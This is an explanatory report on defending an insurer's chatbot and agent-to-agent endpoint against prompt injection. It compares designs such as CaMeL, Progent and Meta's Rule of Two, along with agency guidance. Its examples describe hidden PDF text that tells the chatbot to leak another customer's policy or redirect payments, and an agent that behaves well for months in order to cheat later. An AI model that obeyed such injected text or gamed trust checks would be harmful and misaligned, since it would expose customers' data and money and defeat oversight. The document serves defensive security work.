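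The model that fills in the form can also make mistakes or fall for an injection. The checking program catches text that doesn't belong on the form, but it passes wrong values that are valid because it never compares the form with the original message. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that the program catches whatever goes wrong at this step. A hidden line in Maria's PDF could change "business use" to "private use", or turn a request for a quote into a cancellation if the form includes policy changes. Gomaa and colleagues designed the 864 attacks to manipulate an assistant, not to mislead a form-filling model. An insurer should therefore leave risky actions off the visitors' form.

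Free text is the hardest part to fit into a form. An insurer can list vehicle types but not every way a branch can damage a van. It can replace the garage's note with a label, so that the chatbot files "damage_note_1" with the claim without reading the note. An employee can then read the original. If the chatbot has to judge the damage itself, a model has to read the note, and the form no longer protects that model. The label also doesn't protect an employee's AI assistant that later opens the claims file and reads the note.

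Free text also caused leaks in the other direction. In the insurance tests, the rules allowed the assistant to share recent claims because an insurer needs them. Some records included a written description of the exact equipment and amounts, which the assistant shared along with the rest.

### Two models with different powers

Another approach is to assume that hostile text will fool any model that reads it, and to give that model no power to do damage. In the two-model pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed, one model plans the work and uses tools but never reads outside text, which goes to a second model that has no tools. An ordinary program stores the second model's output under a label, and the first model can use the label without seeing the output.

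CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, also keeps track of where each piece of data came from and who may receive it. Suppose that one of the insurer's employees asks a CaMeL agent to e-mail Maria the repair date from her garage's note, which contains the hidden instruction to pay the bill:

1. The planning model sees only the employee's request. It writes a short program that fetches the note, extracts a date, looks up Maria's e-mail address in the customer database and sends her the date.
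2. An interpreter, a conventional piece of software, runs the program. It fetches the note and tags it as coming from the garage.
3. The reading model receives the note and has to return a date. The hidden line may fool it, but it has no payment tool to call.
4. The interpreter tags the date as coming from the garage and the address as coming from the customer database.
5. Before it sends the e-mail, the interpreter checks the insurer's rules. The address comes from the insurer's own records and Maria may see the date, so the e-mail goes out. A rule could have blocked an address taken from the note.

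The hidden line can't add a payment because the planning model wrote the whole program before any model read the note. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026), a comparison of several defences, rates CaMeL as fully protecting both the choice of tool calls and the flow of data between them. But the garage could still supply a false date, and Maria would receive it.

CaMeL's guarantee depends on a trusted user, correct tags and sensible rules. CaMeL also leaves open side channels, which are indirect ways to learn a secret. If a program contacts an outside server only when Maria has an open claim, the server's owner learns about the claim from the contact alone. Debenedetti and colleagues demonstrated such channels themselves, as Narisetty and colleagues note.

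According to the same summary, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks while under attack, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent, and none of the injections covered by its guarantee succeeded. It used nearly three times as much text, which roughly triples the cost of running the model.

Later tests by developers of competing designs were less favourable:

- *AgentSys* (2026) confirms that no attack succeeded against CaMeL but reports that it completed only 30% of jobs in the absence of an attack.
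- Garby (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that switching on CaMeL's rules halved the number of banking jobs it completed. His own design completed about as many as CaMeL did without its rules, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.
- Sequeira and Iqbal (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, cite a result of 0% on open-ended tasks, in which the agent has to read something before it can know what to do next.

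These researchers had an interest in showing CaMeL's weaknesses, and differences in models and settings may explain part of the gap between 77% and 30%. But the 0% follows from CaMeL's design, because the planning model can't read a message and so can't write a program for whatever it requires. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL out of their attacks because its design made the attack certain to fail in most of their scenarios. They add that such designs suit only a limited set of tasks.

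### Rules for each tool call

A company can also keep its existing agent and check every tool call against fixed rules. Progent does this, and its developers report that it cut successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, where Progent reduced attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack they designed to target Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. They tried only one attack template on a weak model and present the result as a single data point. Ma and colleagues compared five defences, and Progent was the only one that the adaptive attacker didn't weaken on GPT-4o-mini.

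Rules enforced outside the model are probably harder to get around because persuasive text has no effect on them. An attacker needs to find an action that the rules allow and that still helps them.

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested a similar gate on agents that run commands on a computer. The agent had to submit each action in a structured form, and a program outside the model approved or refused it. Each approval let the agent run only the exact command the gate had examined, and only once. Attack success fell from 98.3% to 7.7%, but the gate also refused 11.1% of legitimate actions. At that rate, one honest customer in nine would need help from an employee.

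Sequeira and Iqbal's system learns from records of an agent's normal behaviour, which avoids the work of writing rules by hand. It checks whether a new tool call and the source of each detail in it fit those records, and sends doubtful cases to a language model. It blocked 94.3% of injections that would otherwise have succeeded and allowed about 95% of legitimate runs. An insurer with a new chatbot would have no such records, and the system does not cover attacks by the user.

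There is little evidence of these designs in everyday use. Filters are already sold commercially, such as Google's Model Armor. Narisetty and colleagues say that adding outside rules to existing agents is a solved problem, at least in prototype. They also mention a deployed version of FIDES, which tags data much as CaMeL does. That version treats untagged data as trusted, so one forgotten tag could let hostile text through. An insurer should treat untagged data as untrusted.

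### When the requester is untrusted too

CaMeL is designed to trust the user, so it takes its plan from the user's request. The systems built by Gao and colleagues and by Sequeira and Iqbal rest on the same assumption and look for actions that the user didn't ask for. At the insurer, however, the request comes from a stranger. If a dishonest customer asks for his neighbour's policy, an unmodified CaMeL agent would write a program to fetch it. The action would match the request, so nothing would look like an injection.

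Abdelnabi and colleagues make the same objection to these designs. They argue that a conversation between agents has no clear boundary between a trusted user and untrusted data, because handling the other agent's questions is part of the task. Narisetty and colleagues add that a trusted user can also unknowingly paste in hostile text.

The insurer therefore has to take permissions from the verified end user and treat the whole request as data. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the general point that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorised, and advises companies to verify on whose behalf an agent acts. Combining the designs above, the insurer could handle the dishonest customer's message as follows:

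1. The server checks the token that came with the message and stores the customer's identity where no model can change it.
2. A reading model without tools turns the message into one of a few request types, such as "quote" or "view policy", and fills in the fields for that type.
3. An ordinary program checks the form. The "view policy" form has no field for a name.
4. The insurer's own fixed procedure for that request type runs. Nobody writes a new plan based on the visitor's words.
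5. The lookup tool takes the customer's identity from the server, so it can only return his own policy.
6. A chatbot model writes the reply. Its context contains the form and that policy, and it has no tools for finding anything else.

The customer would still see only his own policy, however persuasive his message. If the token identifies only the distributor, the insurer should offer only quotes and general information.

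Some attacks would remain. The hidden line in the garage's note could make the reading model choose the wrong request type and start a change to Maria's bank details. The insurer would still need Maria to confirm the change on its own page. It can also borrow from Jing by making her approval valid only once, for a single account number.

False statements, such as the invented cancellation insurance in the experiment by Nakash and colleagues, would also remain a problem. A form would record such a claim and CaMeL would correctly tag it as coming from the customer, but neither would check whether it was true. The procedure has to look up the purchase in the insurer's records, and pass the case to an employee if the records are inconclusive.

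None of the experiments described here tests this combination. Some evidence supports each part, but the connections between them could fail, for example if a programmer lets the lookup tool accept a policy number from the form because this is convenient for distributors.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quick way to spot a dangerous design. Under the rule, an agent that works without supervision should have no more than two of these three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change something or communicate with the outside. If it needs all three, a person or another reliable check should approve its actions.

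One of Meta's hypothetical examples is a public travel assistant. It has the first two properties because it reads the web and has a user's private details. Meta would limit the third by asking for human confirmation before any booking or payment, and by stopping the assistant from visiting web addresses it has built itself, since these could carry private data to an attacker.

An insurer has to apply the rule more strictly. Meta's assistant talks to the person whose details it holds, so a reply to that person isn't a leak. When the insurer's chatbot answers a distributor's agent, every reply goes outside the company. The chatbot therefore has the first and third properties as soon as it accepts a connection, and the rule bars it from unsupervised access to private data. Under this reading, the chatbot may give quotes, but it may not have search access to all policies. Limiting it to the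 verified customer's own policy is a reasonable exception, because the reply then contains only what that customer is already allowed to see.

Meta also allows an agent to change properties during a session if this breaks the chain an attack would need. The insurer could collect the claim details in one conversation, then start a new one that receives only the checked fields and has access to Maria's policy. This works only if A2A's shared history doesn't carry the old conversation into the new one.

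Meta has not published a test of the rule, and it warns that a design can follow the rule and still fail, for example if people approve requests without reading them. The rule also doesn't cover lesser harms, such as false information in a reply, so a chatbot that follows it could still misquote the terms of Maria's cover.

### How much usefulness to give up

Tests on simple tasks can hide how much a defence interferes with legitimate work. *AgentDyn* (2026) compares five defences on AgentDojo and on a harder set of open-ended tasks, using GPT-4o. Without a defence, the model completed about half the tasks in each set while under attack. Most defences kept completion above 50% on AgentDojo, but every defence built on GPT-4o sharply reduced it on the harder tasks. Attacks on these defended agents very rarely succeeded, largely because the agents refused so much legitimate work. Meta SecAlign,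 which uses its own model, did best, but its completion rate still fell from about 80% to 53%.

Some researchers combine security and usefulness into one score. *AgentSys* multiplies the share of jobs completed by the share of attacks resisted:

| Defence | Jobs completed | Attacks resisted | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | 59.9% | 64.8% | 38.8 |
| Protect AI | 40.6% | 93.2% | 37.9 |
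| CaMeL | 30.0% | 100% | 30.0 |

Spotlighting scores better than CaMeL by this measure, even though it lets through more than a third of attacks. The score counts a failed job and a successful attack as equally bad, which may be fair for a tool that drafts e-mails. But an insurer that sends Maria's claim payment to a thief has to replace the money and explain the mistake to a regulator, which is worse than losing a sale because it failed to give her a quote.

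The extra checks also take time and money. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) tests a system that tracks private data through an agent and blocks it from reaching the wrong place. The system added 1.7 cents to each run, or $1,700 a day at 100,000 runs, and made runs 37% slower. It still misses some leaks and blocks some legitimate transfers. Its developers also warn that an attacker might split one private fact across several harmless-looking pieces, for example by asking for a customer's street in one message and her house number in another.

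An insurer can accept more refusals and delays for some requests than for others. Most visitors want quotes, which a form backed by a rating engine can provide with little loss of usefulness. Only a few tools can reveal a policy, move money or change a contract. If the insurer applies the strictest checks to those tools, the refusals and delays will affect the small share of customers who use them.

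## What official guidance advises, applied to an insurer's chatbot

Cybersecurity agencies in six countries have published advice on securing AI agents. None of it is law, and it is based more on expert judgement and companies' experience than on tests. It can still help an insurer choose among defences, although it is written mainly for companies that run agents, not for companies whose systems other people's agents connect to.

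### Who wrote the advice

The most detailed document is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with CISA and the National Security Agency in the United States and the national cybersecurity centres of Canada, New Zealand and Britain. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. The agencies recommend more than a hundred practices and illustrate the risks with invented scenarios, but they give no figures for how much any practice reduces attacks. They admit that gaps in current evaluation methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably.

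Singapore has two guidance documents on agentic AI. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, is an addendum to the agency's 2024 guidelines on AI security and covers topics including communication between agents and the A2A protocol. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that the agency released the final version on 17 June after a public consultation in 2025, and that the document's measures are voluntary. The other document is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, the country's technology and media regulator. It covers accountability as well as security, and includes case studies from companies such as the bank OCBC.

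The NCSC's advice on prompt injection, quoted earlier on confused deputies, comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, an NCSC technical director. He bases his argument on how language models work, so his conclusions apply wherever the hostile text comes from.

Some of the joint advice is hard to apply to a visiting agent. For example, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want agents to prove that they are running expected, unmodified code. An insurer can demand this of software it buys, but a distributor may change its model every month and has little reason to reveal the details. The agencies also recommend one audit log for all exchanges between agents, but the insurer can record only its own side of a conversation with a distributor.

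According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), a customer's AI assistant booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed in an incident in August. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) responded by reminding people to use agents carefully. That advice may help the assistant's owner, but the gym can't rely on every visitor following it. Its booking system needs to reject early bookings and stop one customer from changing another's place.

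### Where the advice agrees and differs

All of the guidance recommends that companies limit what an agent can reach. David C suggests judging the danger by the worst an attacker could do with direct use of the chatbot's tools. He also endorses a rule from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's.

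Maria's message may contain a note from her garage, which has no right to see her policy. Under this rule, a model that reads the note should therefore have no access to the policy, even if Maria has logged in. The form-based procedure described earlier complies because the model that reads the note has no tools and is never given the policy.

The joint guidance and IMDA both recommend human approval for actions that are costly or hard to reverse. The joint guidance adds that the system's designers must decide which actions need approval, because a manipulated agent could decide that an action doesn't need it. IMDA warns that people can't supervise every step at scale and tend to trust automated systems too readily. It suggests monitoring how often reviewers overrule the agent and how long they take. For example, an employee who approves 500 changes in a row, spending four seconds on each,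 probably isn't reading them.

The documents differ most on which jobs to give an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. IMDA describes agents writing to a database or making a payment after a person approves. Under the stricter advice, a chatbot could answer product questions and collect details for quotes, but it shouldn't read Maria's policy. An insurer could still offer policy lookups by having a conventional program put the policy details into a fixed reply that no language model reads. That reply would be less helpful if Maria had an unusual question.

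The six agencies recommend filters for prompt injection but describe input controls as only a partial remedy. David C warns against blocking known phrases, because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways, and tells companies to beware of products that claim to stop prompt injection. An insurer can follow both by using a filter to catch crude attempts and designing everything behind it on the assumption that the filter will fail. The adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues support that assumption.

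The agencies also suggest giving agents trust scores and lowering a score after unusual behaviour. Reid and colleagues point out that an agent can behave well for months in order to cheat later. The insurer can account for both by removing permissions from agents with low scores without ever granting extra ones for high scores.

Companies gave feedback on both Singaporean documents. CrowdStrike, which sells security software, strongly supports the draft addendum's risk-based approach in its *Request for Comment Response* (2025). The American Chamber of Commerce in Singapore also sent comments, in its *Response to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) Public Consultation* (2025). Feedback from more than 60 companies shaped version 1.5 of the governance framework. IMDA doesn't say which company asked for what, but its additions suggest that companies wanted the framework to cover risks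 from several agents interacting, third-party products as a factor in risk assessments, and how controls that rules enforce compare with controls that exist only in a model's instructions.

### Four requests from the distributor's agent

The design below applies this advice to four requests the distributor's agent might make. Each message goes through the same form-based procedure. The caps are examples, and an insurer would set its own based on its normal traffic.

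| | Product question | Quote | Policy lookup | Change of bank details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Identity required** | Distributor's certificate | Certificate and the distributor's number for the customer | Certificate and a token naming Maria, issued after she logs in with the insurer | The same, then a new login by Maria |
| **Data the chatbot may see** | Published product documents | Quote form and premium | The parts of Maria's policy that she asked about | Whether a change is pending, but no account numbers |
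| **Tool limits** | Search those documents | Ask the rating engine for a price | Read the policy of the customer named in the token | Send Maria a link to the insurer's own page |
| **Cap per customer** | 60 an hour | 20 different quotes a day | 10 a day | One pending change, two a month |
| **Human approval** | None | None | Maria approves the distributor's access once | Maria enters and confirms the account; an employee checks doubtful cases |
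| **Log entry** | Message, documents used, reply | Message, attachments, form, premium | Token used, fields returned, reply | Request, login, old and new account, who approved |

The joint guidance tells companies to keep a registry of trusted agents and refuse any agent that isn't in it. If the insurer applied this to its public chat, it would have to turn away Maria's own assistant, assuming it could recognise the assistant as an agent. The insurer can instead use the registry for its A2A endpoint and leave the public chat open to anyone. Anonymous visitors can ask product questions and get quotes, subject to their own caps. An agent gains nothing by pretending to be human, because a person who hasn't logged in gets the same service.

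The insurer can give Maria a quote without knowing her name, but it needs to tell the distributor's customers apart, so the distributor assigns each one a number. A hostile agent could invent a new number for every message, so the insurer also needs to cap total requests from the distributor's account. If the distributor normally sends 100,000 requests a day, the insurer could set the cap at 120,000 and raise it before a planned advertising campaign.

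The quote cap counts distinct sets of answers, not messages. When the distributor's agent repeats a request after a lost connection, the server returns the stored price and doesn't count the request again. Maria can compare four deductibles and use only four quotes. Someone trying to reconstruct the price list has to keep changing the answers, so they reach the cap quickly.

A token for policy lookups should be read-only. When Maria approves the distributor's access, the insurer's page should show her which details the distributor will receive and let her end the access later.

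The chatbot has no tool for changing a bank account and can only start a process in which Maria logs in again and types the account number herself. The insurer sends the link for this to the phone number or e-mail address already on file, so an attacker can't redirect it by supplying new contact details. It also sends the link to an employee if the contact details changed recently or a large claim payment is due. The agent's part is small enough to fit the agencies' advice on low-risk tasks, even though changing a bank account is risky.

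### Caps, approvals and logs in practice

None of the four tools can pay anyone, so the chatbot's spending limit for payments is zero. But the insurer still pays for every reply its language model writes. If a reply costs two pence and an attacker opens 1,000 conversations of 200 turns each, the insurer pays £4,000. A limit of 15 turns per conversation would reduce that to £300, and few customers should need more turns for a van quote.

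Caps slow an attacker but don't stop them. At the 0.1% success rate assumed earlier, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts a day for 30 days has about a 45% chance of succeeding at least once. The cap is useful only if someone notices the attack in the meantime.

David C recommends watching for failed tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine their attacks and will fail along the way. The insurer could block a customer number after three refused requests for private data and send the case to an employee. An innocent customer whose PDF contains hidden malicious instructions would trigger the same block, so the employee should check the file before accusing anyone.

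In the table, employees check only doubtful bank changes because checking every request would take too much time. If, as a rough estimate, the insurer received 100,000 requests a day and an employee spent three minutes on each, the checks would take 5,000 hours of work a day. If 200 of those requests were bank changes and one in ten looked doubtful, checking the doubtful ones would take one hour a day.

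For each request, the log should record the model's version, the checking program's decision and the reason for that decision. An investigator could then tell whether the model misread a harmless message or the program allowed something it should have refused. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise companies to prevent agents from writing to the logs and to have a person review any request to delete a log before it is carried out. Otherwise, an attacker who fools the chatbot might be able to erase the evidence.

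The agencies warn that complete logs become large and repetitive, which makes useful signals hard to find. The logs also contain Maria's personal details and the hostile text. The insurer could keep a short, searchable record of each decision and store the original messages separately. It could let only a few investigators read those messages and block access for any AI assistant with broad permissions.

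### A hostile PDF in a quote request

Suppose that Maria asks for a van quote and attaches her old policy. Somebody has hidden text in the PDF that falsely claims she has passed an identity check. It also tells the chatbot to send back her neighbour's policy and to pay her future claims into another account. The message goes through the design as follows:

1. The insurer's server recognises the distributor's certificate and finds the distributor in the registry. Both checks are correct, and neither concerns the PDF.
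2. A filter reads the text and misses the hidden instructions.
3. The reading model believes them. Instead of a quote form, it fills in a policy lookup and a change of bank details.
4. The checking program deletes the neighbour's name and the account number, because the forms have no fields for them.
5. The program looks for a token that permits the two requests. Maria only wanted a quote and hasn't logged in, so there is no token, and the program refuses both.
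6. The log records two refusals with the original PDF. The chatbot asks the distributor's agent to send the quote details again without the attachment.

The token check at the fifth step stops the attack even though the model was fooled. The message's sentence about an identity check has no effect because the program checks only for a token on the server.

The result is worse if Maria logged in last month and the distributor still has a valid token. The neighbour's policy is still safe because the lookup can return only Maria's. But the chatbot sends Maria's policy details to the distributor's agent, although she asked only for a quote. That agent has read the same PDF, and if the hidden text has hijacked it too, it may forward the details to the attacker. The insurer can reduce this risk by making lookup tokens expire after an hour and then requiring Maria to approve access again.

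Maria might also receive an unexpected link for changing her bank details. The attacker's account number isn't on the page, so she can't approve it by accident, but the message may alarm her and lead to a phone call. An attacker who already has her password and phone could complete the change himself. The insurer could wait a day before paying into a new account and tell her about the change by e-mail and post, so she has a chance to object.

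The design also doesn't catch an answer that is valid but false, such as private use instead of business use. Maria would then get a premium that was too low, and she might find out only when the insurer disputed a claim. To prevent that, the insurer should show her the answers used to set the price before she buys. If the distributor's agent can't be relied on to display them in full, the insurer should show them on its own page.

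### Shutting off one distributor

Suppose an insurer logs 400 refused policy lookups in an hour, all from one distributor's agent but under many different customer numbers. Blocking the numbers one by one would be too slow if the agent is making them up. The insurer has to restrict the distributor's account instead, while keeping the public chat open to everyone.

An insurer can quickly restrict a distributor's access if it has given every distributor its own certificate and registry entry. The entry could have three settings: full access, quotes only and blocked. An automatic rule can switch the account to quotes only, which protects private data at once and keeps most of the sales. An employee then decides whether to block the account completely. A complete block makes sense if the insurer suspects someone has stolen the distributor's key.

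The server must check the registry entry on every request. In one scenario in the joint guidance, a customer-support agent checks permissions only when it starts up. After an attacker compromises a scheduling component, the agent keeps relying on its old permissions, and the attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. At the insurer, the same mistake would let a blocked distributor continue any task it had already opened.

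Besides changing the setting, the insurer has to revoke the tokens that let this distributor act for its customers, cancel the distributor's open tasks and remove its callback addresses. The insurer should then search the claims files for text that arrived through the account. Maria's password and her access to the insurer's website are unaffected.

The public chat continues to work if it runs on separate servers with separate credentials. The blocked agent might return through the public chat by posing as a person, but it would get only product answers and quotes, within the cap set for visitors. Separate servers also keep the public chat from slowing down if the distributor sends a flood of messages.

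The insurer should practise all of this in advance, as the agencies recommend for incident plans generally. An exercise would show, for example, whether anyone is authorised to disconnect the company's largest distributor on a Saturday night. The contract should let the insurer do this without notice and set conditions for reconnecting, such as a new key and an explanation of what happened.

### What the controls cost

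Customers will notice some of the delay. Filling in the forms slows each reply. To look up a policy, Maria has to leave the distributor's site to log in, and some customers will give up at that point. The one-day wait before paying into a new account would be hard on someone who needs the money for a hotel after a fire, so an employee must be able to shorten it after a phone call.

The insurer can estimate lost sales. If the checks wrongly reject 1% of 50,000 daily quote requests, 500 customers don't get a price. If one quote in 50 normally leads to a sale, the insurer loses ten sales a day. The true number might be lower because some customers will try again, or higher if the distributor's agent responds to errors by ranking the insurer last.

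Upkeep may cost more in the long run than building the system. Somebody has to renew certificates, remove distributors whose contracts have ended, and update the quote form whenever the insurer changes a product. In version 1.5, IMDA added advice on managing changes because a small change can have an outsized effect. For instance, a new reading model might confuse "cancel my quote" with "cancel my policy". The insurer would have to rerun its attack tests and a sample of ordinary requests after each such change.

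The agencies recommend introducing an agent in stages, and New Business reports similar advice from the NCSC to start small and plan for failure. An insurer could begin with product questions from one distributor, add quotes once the logs look normal, and offer policy lookups only after it has practised a shutdown. A small insurer might stop at quotes. Existing customers would lose some convenience, but the insurer would not need customer tokens or staff to review changes to bank details, and its chatbot would have no private records to leak.
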